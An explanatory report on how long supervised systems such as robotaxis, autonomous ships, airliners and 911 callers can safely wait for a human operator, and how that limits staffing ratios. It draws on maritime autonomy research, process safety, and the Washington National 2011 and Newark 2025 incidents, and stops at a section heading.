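# What a supervised system does while it waits for a human, and how that limits the number one person can supervise

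## What is a tolerable response delay, and what sets it?

In remote supervision, a person at a distance makes some of the decisions for several machines or people that otherwise manage on their own. An air traffic controller does this for airline crews, a call-taker at 911 (the American emergency number) does it for callers, and a remote assistant does it for driverless cars when their software cannot resolve a situation. Below, "operator" refers to anyone in these three roles, and "supervised party" refers to a person or machine that depends on an operator for an answer.

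The arrangement saves labour because each supervised party needs its operator only now and then. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, or fewer if part of the fleet was parked. Remote assistance agents give the car advice or confirmation while it controls its own motion, unlike remote drivers, who control the motion directly.

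When several systems share an operator, their requests sometimes arrive at once, and all but one must wait. In the meantime, an aircraft keeps flying, while a robot may stop, creep forward or carry on as before. What a supervised system does between needing an answer and receiving it is its fallback behaviour. Some fallback behaviours stay safe for hours and others for seconds, so there is no single tolerable delay.

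### The parts of a response delay

The response delay is the time from when the system sends a request to when it receives a usable answer. The request travels to the operations centre and waits in a queue until an operator is free. The operator notices it, works out what is happening and decides what to do, and the answer travels back. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the operator's part of this delay into four steps: detect, understand, decide and act. The paper is about chemical plants, but the steps are much the same for an operator looking at a stalled car through its cameras.

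Signal latency, the part of the response delay spent transmitting data, has the best public figures. They come from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report for which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven American developers of driverless vehicles. Average one-way latencies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, and Nuro reported 200. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, while Zoox reported a worst case of 333. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to travel from vehicle to operator and 80 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst case.

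Markey's office treats these latencies as a safety problem because a dangerous situation on the road can develop in tenths of a second. That concern is justified for remote driving. The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla told it that its operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, a speed at which the car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. For remote assistance, the office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a dangerous latency, and the network adds little to the total delay. A round trip to one of Waymo's overseas agents takes about half a second. If the agent then needs 20 seconds to look at the scene and answer, the network accounts for about 2 per cent of the delay. If the request has also waited two minutes in a queue, the network accounts for less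 than half of one per cent.

None of the companies' figures covers time in a queue. All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their cars need help, the first number an outsider would want for estimating that time. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* gives Waymo's own account of a power cut in San Francisco, when a spike in requests caused a backlog and waiting cars blocked traffic. A bill that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced with the report would set standards for latency between vehicle and operator, but a company could meet them and still leave a car waiting in a queue for ten minutes.

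A fast answer also has to be correct. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

### The deadline and the response time

The clearest vocabulary for response delay comes from research on autonomous ships. Merchant ships move slowly and usually have room to manoeuvre, so their designers can count on a human ashore to take over in time, and have had to ask how long that person can take. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) describes any division of labour between human and machine by two durations.

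The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator may need to reach the control position, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the process safe by itself. Both are defined for a specified situation and change with it. The three researchers build two scales from these times.

| Degree | Of automation | Of human control |
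|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL = 0 | None: T_MR is infinite |
| 1 | Partial: T_DL > 0, but of unknown length | Available: T_MR above about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained: T_DL exceeds a time the system can calculate | Discontinuous: T_MR above about 1 minute |
| 3 | Full: T_DL is infinite | Continuous: T_MR near 0 |

The twenty minutes stand for a crew that is asleep and must get to the bridge, the one minute for a crew that is awake and busy with something else. Rødseth and colleagues call both rough indications. An operator may leave the controls only when

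T_DL > T_MR,

that is, when the machine can hold out for longer than the human can take. One ship passes through several cells of the table on a single voyage, with an empty bridge on a calm night at sea and a full one in port. A ship also runs many functions at once, each with its own deadline, and the shortest governs. If the navigation system can cope for forty minutes and the power supply for five, the ship has five.

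Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, suggest a T_MR of under 10 seconds for an operator who is already watching, under 120 seconds for one in a remote control centre who must leave another task, and under 10 minutes for one who is elsewhere and possibly asleep. These figures come from experience with conventional shipping and are only indicative. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), think T_MR is very likely less than a minute for an operator in a control centre. They assume that each operator looks after at most six ships and can pass difficult cases to colleagues behind the front desk. They present the estimate as an opinion, based partly on experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough for car drivers.

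That estimate runs from the alert to the takeover. It has no term for a second ship that calls while the operator is still dealing with the first, and neither does the definition of T_MR in the 2021 paper. Counting queueing time in T_MR therefore extends the definition to a case it does not cover, the shared operator:

T_MR = longest wait in the queue + longest time to reach the task, understand it and be ready to act.

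Unlike a walk to the bridge, a wait in a queue has no longest plausible duration, which complicates the extension. Whoever plans the staffing has to choose a cutoff, such as the wait that 99 requests in 100 do not exceed, and accept that the condition will sometimes fail. The 2021 definition also leaves a smaller gap at the end of the delay, because it measures only until the operator is ready to act, before any answer has gone out. Fjørtoft and Rødseth measure until the operator can give the correct response, which is closer to the response delay for a waiting machine.

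This report uses "fallback" more broadly than the ship papers do. In those papers, the controller keeps sailing while it waits for the operator, and the fallback starts when T_DL runs out and the controller switches to a minimal risk condition, such as stopping and holding position. Here, fallback behaviour covers the entire wait, including both the continued sailing and the stop, because the machine does both without an answer. T_DL is then the shortest time for which the whole of that behaviour is sure to keep the situation safe. The wider meaning matters because a stop may have a deadline of its own. Rødseth and colleagues point out that a ship at sea with a stopped engine may not be fully safe.

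### Why the machine should know its own deadline

Partial and constrained automation may steer equally well, but they differ in whether the system can predict how long it will keep steering well, which determines whether an operator can look away.

Rødseth and Wennersberg illustrate this with a ship's autopilot. On open water with nothing ahead, the officer knows that no collision is possible for some time and can leave the autopilot unattended. Among obstacles, the autopilot holds its course just as accurately, but nobody can say how long that course will stay safe, so the officer has to stay and judge. If the autopilot is connected to an anti-collision radar, the officer can leave again, because the radar sounds an alarm early enough for a human to respond, even though the steering is no better. Accordingly, they describe T_DL as the time for which the automation can "look ahead" and reliably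 predict that it will not need the operator. They require continuous attention where T_DL is above zero but the automation cannot determine its value.

Unknown deadlines greatly increase staffing needs, because a machine with an unknown deadline occupies a whole operator, however capable it is. A machine that can give three minutes' warning leaves its operator free to supervise others, even if it is less capable. Known deadlines also let a control centre prioritize the request with the least time left, instead of answering requests in the order they arrive.

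Fjørtoft and Rødseth explain how a designer could calculate the deadline. The designer describes the operation as a set of states, gives each transition between states a minimum duration, and adds up the durations along every path from the present state to the point where the fallback must start. The shortest total is the deadline, T_DL. In their example, a ship follows a planned track, and its fallback is a full stop. The ship enters a more demanding state when another vessel is on course to come within one nautical mile, and a third state as the conflict becomes more serious. The deadline will most likely be shorter in the later states because fewer steps remain before the fallback.

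The calculation doesn't work for states in which nobody can know beforehand whether the automation will find a solution. Fjørtoft and Rødseth associate such states with artificial intelligence in particular. They suggest that the designer either cap the time the software may spend trying before it alerts the operator, or assign the state to the operator from the start. Either choice makes the deadline definite, but some calls to the operator will turn out to have been unnecessary. The deadline also depends on the accuracy of the prediction behind it. Rødseth and colleagues concede that no model can predict what the human at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation, and a busy street has many people whose actions are similarly hard to predict.

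### How harm grows during a wait

A deadline makes sense when something bad happens at a definite moment. Often there is no such moment, and it helps to ask how the harm changes as the wait goes on.

Sometimes a system can wait a long time without causing harm. A delivery robot that halts in a fenced yard on a dry afternoon could stay there for an hour without endangering anyone. Its deadline depends on when something, such as a flat battery or nightfall, would make further waiting harmful.

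In other cases, the harm builds up steadily. A robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane holds up more people with each minute, and may block an ambulance. No physical event sets the deadline, so somebody has to decide how much obstruction is acceptable. The tolerable delay is that amount divided by the rate at which the obstruction accumulates.

In other cases, a delay does no harm until the system reaches a critical point, and then the harm is sudden and severe. Akintoye and Harrow give the example of the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, where a failed sensor kept the high-level alarm from reaching the operator and an independent safety switch also failed. The rising fuel did no damage until the tank overflowed, and an explosion followed. Near such a point, a delay only a couple of minutes longer can make the difference between no harm and loss of life.

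The most useful statistic of the response delay depends on whether harm builds steadily or occurs suddenly. If harm builds at a steady rate r, the expected harm per request is r times the average delay. If a loss L occurs once the delay exceeds τ, the expected harm is L times the probability of a delay longer than τ, and the average is of little use. For example, one control centre might answer every request in 60 seconds, while another answers 90% of requests in 20 seconds and the rest in 420, so that its average is also 60. The two are equally good for cars blocking a lane, where harm builds steadily. For robots that face a sudden loss after 240 seconds, the first centre always responds in time, but the second responds too late to 10% of requests.

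### The same comparison in chemical and nuclear plants

Process engineers have worked with a quantity of this kind for years. Process safety time, in the definition that EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes from an international standard, is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, on the assumption that the safety function does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it, counting from the alarm, as

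process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change.

They applied the formula to a column that separates xylene, an industrial solvent, and checked the results by simulation because real rates of change are rarely constant. In one simulation, they closed the valve that feeds refrigerant to a condenser and tracked the outlet temperature of a compressor downstream. That temperature is normally 62 °C, the alarm sounds at 80 °C, and the equipment is rated to 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 5 °C a minute, the operator would have eight minutes to respond after the alarm. The other simulations covered pressure rising towards the column's design limit and the liquid level falling at its base.

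In every case the available time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that these alarms could not count as a layer of protection. In the terms used for ships, T_DL was shorter than T_MR, and more diligent operators would not have changed that.

*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) reports a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time. A human sharing attention among several machines is surely less predictable than a valve, but the inequality T_DL > T_MR does not include such a margin.

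In nuclear engineering, a grace period is how long a plant stays safe after an incident without anyone acting. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) attributes a plant's tolerance of operator inaction to its own dynamics, such as a large thermal inertia or wide margins below the safety limits. If a plant heats up slowly, the same staff have more time to respond. A later IAEA glossary gives typical grace periods of 20 minutes to 12 hours and lists automation, passive systems and the properties of materials as ways to obtain them.

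In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks that no human action be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Beyond that, the operating company must compare the time available, taken from engineering models of the fault, with the time required, obtained separately from task analysis, simulation or observation of the operators. ONR notes that it starts the 30 minutes when the operator becomes aware of the problem, while the western European regulators' association starts them at the initiating event. If a fault develops unnoticed for five minutes, 25 minutes remain under the association's rule, but all 30 remain under ONR's. The same problem arises with robots, since a deadline that starts when the robot detects a problem ignores the delay before detection.

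Neither industry offers a complete model for a shared operator. Operators in a reactor's control room don't leave it waiting while they attend to another company's reactor. A designer can also look up the pressure at which a vessel may fail, but no one can look up an equivalent limit for a junction. The practice of measuring the human's time and the machine's time independently, then comparing them, does carry over.

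### One robot, three waits

For example, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, might ask for help 45 metres before a crossing it cannot judge. Ignoring braking distance, it has 30 seconds before it reaches the crossing. The table compares that time with two values of T_MR taken from the ship control rooms, with no queueing time added.

| While it waits, the robot | Time available | If T_MR is 60 s | If T_MR is 120 s |
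|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed | 45 ÷ 1.5 = 30 s | too late | too late |
| slows to 0.5 m/s at once | 45 ÷ 0.5 = 90 s | in time | too late |
| stops on a tram track, with a tram due in four minutes | 240 s less the time to clear the track | in time | in time |

In all three rows, the same operator handles the same number of requests, and each request takes the same amount of work. Only the robot's behaviour and where it waits differ, and these changes raise the tolerable delay from half a minute to nearly four minutes. If the robot needs 10 seconds to get off the track, the answer must arrive within 230 seconds. A three-minute queue followed by a one-minute response would take 240 seconds, which is too long in every row.

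The last row shows that a longer T_DL does not necessarily mean a safer situation. The robot on the track has the longest deadline but by far the worst outcome if the deadline passes. At the crossing it can presumably still stop at the kerb if no answer comes, but on the track it has no fallback, so a planner should require a much smaller chance of a late answer there. If the robot had stopped a metre or two short of the rails, the planner would not have had to account for the tram.

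### The claim

The example suggests a general claim about how many supervised parties one operator can safely have. Set out as premises, it runs:

- P1: A supervised party stays safe while it waits only if a usable answer arrives before its response deadline, T_DL.
- P2: The fallback behaviour and the surroundings set T_DL. The operator's workload does not enter into it.
- P3: Each supervised party added to an operator's charge lengthens the response delay, because requests queue.
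- P4: The safe staffing ratio is the largest one at which the response delay stays below T_DL as often as the stakes require.
- Conclusion: Two fleets with the same operators and the same workload can have different safe staffing ratios if their fallback behaviours differ, so workload alone does not determine the ratio.

P1 follows from the definition of T_DL, and P3 is close to arithmetic as long as the added parties make requests. P2 and P4 are more likely to fail. A robot that stops whenever it is uncertain probably sends more requests than one that continues, so its fallback behaviour would change the workload as well as the deadline, and the two fleets in the conclusion may be rare in practice. P4 assumes that late answers are the first problem to appear. Overloaded operators may start to give bad answers well before they give late ones. Workload would then limit the ratio however long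 the machines could wait, as it does in older estimates of fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate).

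## What does an airliner do when the controller is slow to answer?

When a controller is slow to answer a request, the crew of an airliner under air traffic control keeps flying the clearance it already has. The clearance sets the route, the altitude and the point to which the crew may fly, and each later instruction amends it, so the crew always has an instruction in force. Most silences are short and occur because someone else is talking on the shared frequency, so the crew calls again.

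If the second and third calls also go unanswered, the crew cannot tell from the cockpit whether the problem is their own radio, the controller's equipment or the controller.

### From a missed reply to the lost-communication rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs most of its air traffic control. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, a section of its manual for pilots, lists the other channels to try: the previously assigned frequency, a flight service station (an office that gives pilots weather and relays messages), two long-range radio stations in New York and San Francisco, and the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. No channel has priority, and a crew with enough radios should try them all at once. The crew also sets its transponder, the device that replies to radar, to code 7600, which marks the aircraft on a controller's screen as having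 lost its radio. The FAA warns that nobody will see the code if the aircraft is outside radar coverage.

If nothing works, a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.185, prescribes the rest of the flight. eCFR's *IFR operations*, the government's online text of the rule, separates two kinds of weather. A crew that can see where it is going stays in clear air and lands as soon as practicable. A crew in cloud follows a fixed order of choices:

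- For the route, it flies what the controller last assigned. If the controller was steering it by compass headings, it goes directly to the point at which those headings were aimed. Without an assigned route it flies the one the controller told it to expect, and failing that, the one in its flight plan.
- For altitude, it takes the highest of three values on each segment of the route: the assigned altitude, the altitude it was told to expect, and the minimum safe for instrument flight. A crew assigned 7,000 feet would climb to 9,000 to cross a ridge where that is the minimum, then return to 7,000.
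- For arrival, it leaves the point where its clearance ends at the "expect further clearance" time, if the controller gave one, and times its descent to match the estimated arrival in the flight plan.

The "expect further clearance" time is useful because it lets the controller and the crew know in advance when the wait will end. If a controller tells a crew to circle until 14:20 and the radio fails before then, the crew already knows what to do at 14:20.

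The regulation sets no number of minutes after which silence counts as a failure. The FAA concedes that the regulation cannot cover every case. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and may break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot decides whether a lost radio amounts to an emergency.

Fuel limits how long an airliner can wait. American rules require an airliner on a domestic flight to carry enough to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the flight needs one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. A crew can circle for some time while it waits, but eventually it must land or leave for the alternate.

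The procedure keeps a silent aircraft safe because the controller knows it too. The FAA tells pilots that controllers will assume a silent aircraft is following 91.185, so a controller can predict where it will go and move other traffic out of its way. Uncrewed aircraft that lose their link rely on the same kind of prearranged plan. This works only if someone on the ground can still see and talk to the other aircraft. If the controller's own radio fails, every aircraft on the frequency loses contact at once, and nobody can clear a path for any of them.

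### Washington National, 23 March 2011

Shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011, the only controller in the tower at Washington National Airport fell asleep. RecallCheck's *Aviation Event #5753*, a copy of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation record, lists a gap in service of about 24 minutes, from 00:04 to 00:28. Two airliners landed in that time.

The first was American Airlines flight 1012. The regional radar facility, which handles aircraft until the tower takes over, had cleared it for a visual approach and told it to call the tower. At 00:05 the crew reported that nobody had answered. The radar controller telephoned the tower twice without success, and the crew tried the tower frequency again, then the emergency frequency, 121.5. Still getting no reply, the crew broke off the approach and climbed away. Five minutes after the first report, the pilot said the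 aircraft had a little fuel to spare and would wait before diverting to another airport.

The radar controller then mentioned an earlier incident in which a controller had been locked out of the same tower and aircraft had landed as if the airport had no tower. The pilot chose to do the same. Most U.S. airports have no control tower, and pilots there announce their positions on a shared frequency, listen for one another and arrange their own spacing. The American crew did this on the tower frequency and reported at 00:18 that it had landed, 13 minutes after it first failed to get an answer. It spent the next ten minutes on the ground calling the tower and discussing its occupied gate with maintenance staff.

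United Airlines flight 628 followed. Its crew checked their notices for a tower closure, found none, announced their position as the American crew had done, and were clear of the runway at 00:26. During the approach, both pilots looked for the coloured light signals that a tower can use when radio fails. The captain thought he had seen green ones, but the first officer could not confirm it. There were probably no signals, because the lone controller was asleep.

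Nobody was hurt and neither aircraft diverted, but the incident had a lasting effect on staffing. From the next day, the FAA scheduled a second person on the tower's midnight shift. It also required nine hours off after such shifts and had the tower and the radar facility check their communications every half hour.

The case is good evidence that an airliner crew can tolerate ten minutes of silence from a controller, but the conditions were favorable. The aircraft's radios worked, and the crews had lost contact with only one of their two controllers. The other, a radar controller, was awake and talking to them. They could see the river that pilots follow on the approach, and there was little traffic. The supervisor at the radar facility told investigators that in hindsight he might have kept the American flight circling, and that it would probably have diverted within ten minutes. He had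 no training for losing contact with a major tower.

It is also unclear whether the crews should have landed. The FAA allowed both airlines to fly scheduled instrument operations into certain airports without a working tower if weather reports, traffic information and the necessary facilities were available. Washington National was not on either airline's list of approved airports. FlightGlobal reported that at least one of the airlines denied breaking its own operating rules.

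### Newark, 2025

Since July 2024, controllers in Philadelphia have guided aircraft in and out of Newark using radar data sent over telecommunications lines from New York. On 28 April 2025 the main line failed and the backup did not take over, an FAA official told a Senate panel (Bloomberg Government, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). For about 90 seconds the controllers had neither radar nor radio. Their union told Fox News that they were "unable to see, hear, or talk to" the aircraft under their control (*Air traffic controllers react to FAA tech outage affecting Newark Airport*).

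Three more failures followed within three weeks. The dates and times below come mainly from statements the FAA (2025) published at the time.

| Date in 2025 | What failed | How long | Immediate effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Radar and radio | About 90 s | Aircraft sent into holding patterns |
| 9 May, 3:55 a.m. | Radar and radio | About 90 s | None mentioned by the FAA |
| 11 May | A data line, but the backup kept radar working | No loss of radar | All Newark traffic stopped for about 45 minutes |
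| 19 May, 11:35 a.m. | Radio | About 2 s | None, and aircraft stayed safely separated |

Travel Weekly's *FAA pledges fixes for Newark, but disruptions could continue* reports the holding patterns and another short loss of radio later in the first week. WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport* reports the 45-minute stop, which it says the Transportation Secretary called a precaution. The FAA's statement on that day described only a brief slowing of traffic.

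No aircraft collided, but the public accounts contain little about what each crew did. Muntean reported for CNN, in *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes*, that on 9 May a controller told a FedEx crew he was handing their aircraft to someone else because the screens had gone black again. Passing aircraft to a colleague whose equipment still works is one way to shorten the wait. Newark is more useful as evidence of the harm a short silence causes afterwards.

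Five controllers took trauma leave after the first outage and a sixth was on medical leave, which left 16 certified controllers, according to WHYY's *Is air traffic out of control?*. The FAA said it could not quickly replace them because the work is so specialised. The 90-second outage therefore reduced the number of controllers for weeks, and with it the number of aircraft the facility could handle.

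The effect on flights is harder to isolate. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025) cut scheduled arrivals and departures by 27 per cent, from a baseline of 77 an hour to 56, while a runway was under construction, and set the limit at 68 afterwards. A later order, the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), raised the limit to 72 starting in October 2025. In 2026 the agency extended that limit to October 2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*.

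The outages caused only part of this disruption. The runway closed on 15 April, thirteen days before the first outage, and the FAA's count of about 34 cancelled arrivals a day starts from the closure. So does KVIA's average delay of 137 minutes in the 5 p.m. hour. Before the outages, the FAA had asked airlines to keep to between 31 and 35 arrivals an hour, depending on the time of day, because of the construction. In May it imposed a cap of 28, which was three to seven lower. The outages therefore reduced hourly arrivals during construction by at most roughly that much, and staffing accounts for some of that difference. The controller shortage existed before the outages and continued after them. The area had 22 certified controllers in September 2025, against a target of 46, and 28 by the time of the 2026 extension.

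When the FAA has too few controllers or unreliable equipment, it reduces the number of aircraft each controller must handle, mostly by holding them at their departure airports. For example, when a railway crew cut a fibre line on 21 September 2026, the agency stopped traffic at Newark and four other airports (Prussin and Soisson, 2026, *All ground stops lifted at EWR, JFK, TEB, LGA and PHL*). An airliner can wait safely at a gate for hours, but in a holding pattern it burns its reserve fuel. Air traffic control tolerates slow answers partly because it can decide where most of the waiting takes place.

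### Permitted delay over the ocean

Over the ocean, aircraft are beyond the reach of ground radar and ordinary voice radio, and controllers keep them much farther apart. Communication delays there have numerical limits. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, defines classes of required communication performance (RCP) by how long an exchange between controller and crew may take.

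| Class | 95% of exchanges complete within | 99.9% complete within | Spacing it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP 240 | 210 s | 240 s | The closest oceanic spacings, such as 23 nautical miles between parallel tracks or 30 between aircraft in line |
| RCP 400 | 350 s | 400 s | Wider spacings, and backup channels such as satellite voice |

Communication alone does not earn an aircraft the closer spacing. It must also navigate accurately and report its position often enough.

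The times include how long people take to respond as well as network delay. If an exchange runs past its limit, whoever started it should switch to another procedure. ICAO has therefore set the limit so that only one exchange in a thousand should exceed it.

Closer spacing requires a faster exchange. If an airliner flying at 480 knots veers 30 degrees off its track, towards a parallel track 23 nautical miles away, it closes that gap at 240 knots, or four miles a minute. After 240 seconds it has seven miles left. After 400 seconds it would be almost four miles past the other track. The example leaves out the time needed to notice the error, so the real margin is smaller. In the terms used for ships, the spacing sets the response deadline (T_DL) and the RCP class limits much of the response time (T_MR). Aviation authorities set the spacing and the RCP class together.

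The controller starts the exchange that matters most for this spacing. After noticing that two aircraft may come too close, the controller must contact one of them in time, whether or not either crew has asked for anything.

### What "keep flying" leaves out

An airliner keeps flying while it waits for the controller, and its crew can control the aircraft, navigate and land without help. But the crew often cannot see other traffic, especially in cloud or at night, and keeping aircraft apart is the controller's main job. How long a crew can wait therefore depends on what it is waiting for and on aircraft it may not know about.

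The last two rows below use invented but typical speeds and assume that controllers want aircraft at the same altitude to stay at least three nautical miles apart, a common minimum near airports.

| Situation | What ends the wait | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A cruising crew asks for a higher altitude to save fuel | A somewhat larger fuel bill | Tens of minutes or more |
| A crew wants to land and the tower is silent | Spare fuel runs low and the crew diverts | Roughly 10 to 15 minutes in the 2011 case |
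| One aircraft follows another by 5 miles and is 20 knots faster | The gap falls below 3 miles | (5 − 3) ÷ 20 hours = 6 minutes |
| Two aircraft 10 miles apart fly towards each other at 250 knots each | The gap falls below 3 miles | (10 − 3) ÷ 500 hours = about 50 seconds |

In the last case the aircraft would meet after 72 seconds, before a 90-second blackout like the two at Newark had ended. Controllers try not to leave aircraft on such paths, and they separate most traffic by altitude so that a lapse of attention does no harm. That may be why neither Newark blackout led to a collision, but three minutes in total without an accident is weak evidence of a safe margin.

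Airliners carry a last defence against collision that needs no controller. A collision avoidance system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates when they will be closest, and orders the crew to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds beforehand. This covers the worst case in the table if both aircraft have working transponders. Close to the ground, the system stops issuing these orders because a sudden descent there could itself be fatal.

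The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* describes the collision of an army helicopter and a regional jet on 29 January 2025, about half a mile from Washington National, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. They were about 300 feet up, too low for the collision-avoidance system to order an escape. The NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and for failing to act on the known risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, in which a crew keeps clear of another aircraft by watching it. Although the controller had not gone silent, the collision bears on waiting because it shows that a crew's eyes can be a poor substitute for someone watching all the traffic.

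A crew may also receive a prompt answer that puts it in danger. On 28 March 2025, again at Washington National, a controller cleared a Delta airliner for takeoff as four air force jets approached for a flyby. FLYING traces the near miss to a misunderstanding between air traffic control facilities about when departures had to stop. The military crew saw the airliner, and controllers told the formation to climb and change course. The Delta crew already had its clearance, so no pending request could have revealed the danger.

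The 2011 landings included a smaller example. The crews landed without clearance, but the sleeping controller would also have checked that the runway was empty. The radar controller had not asked American to report when it left the runway, and it had disappeared from his radar just before it touched down. He assumed it had left the runway because he heard the pilot talking to maintenance staff and because aircraft are supposed to leave the runway after landing. He was right, and the runway was empty when United landed.

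### Requests and conflicts in a fleet of robots

A controller answers requests from crews and also watches for conflicts between aircraft. The delay in answering a request starts when the crew calls, and a recording shows how long it lasted. The delay in handling a conflict starts when two paths begin to converge, whether or not anyone notices. If the controller misses the conflict, it never enters a queue, so a manager who measures only answering times won't detect the failure.

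The controller's two jobs, answering requests and watching for conflicts, also grow at different rates. If each aircraft makes two requests an hour, doubling the traffic doubles the requests. The number of pairs that might conflict is n(n − 1) ÷ 2, which is 45 for ten aircraft and 190 for twenty. The controller can quickly rule out most pairs because they are at different altitudes or on different routes, so the work of watching does not rise fourfold, but it can rise faster than the number of requests. The number of aircraft one controller can handle therefore depends partly on how many they can watch, and longer fuel reserves or better lost-communication rules would not remove that limit.

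A driverless car that requests remote assistance has already detected a problem. It also tracks nearby traffic with its own sensors and brakes without permission, so its remote assistant does not have to keep it apart from other vehicles. In that respect it depends on its operator less than an airliner depends on its controller. Airline practice is a fair comparison for the car's requests. An airliner waiting for an answer has a last approved plan, a known end to the wait, and a prearranged course of action if no answer comes.

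The comparison does not hold when a robot makes an error it cannot detect. A car that misreads a closed lane as open sends no request, just as two crews flying in cloud do not report that they are converging. The premise that a supervised party is safe if its answer arrives before T_DL assumes that someone has asked a question. To handle these errors, a company must either pay people to watch, which limits the staffing ratio to the number of vehicles a person can follow at once, or rely on the car's own systems to make them rare enough.

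## What can a 911 caller do before anyone answers?

Unlike an airliner crew, a 911 caller who gets no answer has no approved plan to keep following, and often has no training. The caller's actions depend on the emergency, who else is nearby and what the caller already knows.

The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), a professional body, asks 911 call centres to answer 90 per cent of calls within 15 seconds and 95 per cent within 20. Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026) uses records from 68 centres in and around the largest American cities. Nearly half of those centres missed the standard in 2025. More than 1.3 million callers in 18 cities waited at least 40 seconds that year, and more than 100,000 callers in Kansas City, Missouri, waited a minute or longer.

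### What callers can do alone

Some callers can get out of danger by themselves. Once everyone is out of a burning house, they can wait outside for a long time, but the fire continues to damage the house. WSB-TV reports that one family in DeKalb County, Georgia, spent more than 40 minutes on hold while their home burned.

Other callers can only slow the harm. Firm pressure on a wound reduces bleeding, and chest compressions keep some blood moving to the brain after the heart has stopped. A caller can also drive the patient to hospital or ask a neighbour to do it. Mother Jones describes a January 2024 case in Georgia in which a stray bullet hit a woman in the neck and face. Several people tried and failed to reach 911, so her brother drove her to hospital.

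First aid does not always give a caller much more time. In January 2023, a man in St. Louis accidentally shot himself in the leg while driving. He pulled over, tried to treat the wound and called 911, but never reached a dispatcher. Security camera footage appears to show him motionless two minutes after the shot.

Some people can do nothing useful. A person alone with a stroke may be unable to speak or reach the door, and needs hospital treatment. A small child may not know what to do, and someone hiding from an intruder cannot leave or talk. In 2018, a teenager in Cincinnati died after being trapped by a minivan seat. He had got through to 911 but could not answer the dispatcher's questions because his phone was in his pocket, Fox News reported.

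### What each minute costs in cardiac arrest

Researchers have measured the harm caused by waiting better for cardiac arrest than for any other emergency. The heart stops pumping and the person collapses within seconds. Three treatments matter: cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is chest compressions with or without rescue breaths; defibrillation, an electric shock that can restore a normal rhythm; and advanced life support, the drugs and airway care that paramedics provide. A bystander can give CPR without equipment.

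A model from King County, Washington, published in 1993, estimates the chance of survival from the delay to each treatment, in minutes after the collapse:

survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to defibrillation) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced life support).

A patient who received all three immediately would have a 67 per cent chance of survival. With no treatment, that chance falls by 5.5 percentage points a minute, the sum of the three rates, and reaches zero after about 12 minutes. Once someone starts compressions, only the other two rates apply, and the chance falls by 3.2 points a minute. The model is based on 1,667 patients whose prospects were unusually good. All had heart disease and were in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can correct.

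Suppose an ambulance crew would deliver a shock 8 minutes after the collapse, and advanced life support after 12, if the 911 call were answered promptly. With a two-minute hold, the shock would come after 10 minutes and advanced life support after 14. How much the hold delays chest compressions depends on who gives them.

| Who starts compressions | Survival with a prompt answer | Survival after a two-minute hold | Loss |
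|---|---|---|---|
| The caller, unaided, at 1 minute | 30.7% | 24.3% | 6.4 points |
| The caller, once coached, at 3 minutes (5 after the hold) | 26.1% | 15.1% | 11 points |
| The ambulance crew, at 8 minutes (10 after the hold) | 14.6% | 3.6% | 11 points |

The hold cuts the patient's chance by about a fifth in the first row, two-fifths in the second and three-quarters in the third. Compressions protect the patient against a late answer only if the caller starts them before anyone answers.

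Compressions slow the harm to the patient, but it still accumulates from the first minute, so the response deadline, T_DL, is zero. At least for these patients, a call centre therefore cannot treat a 15-second answer as harmless and a 20-second answer as a failure.

### How well the rates hold up

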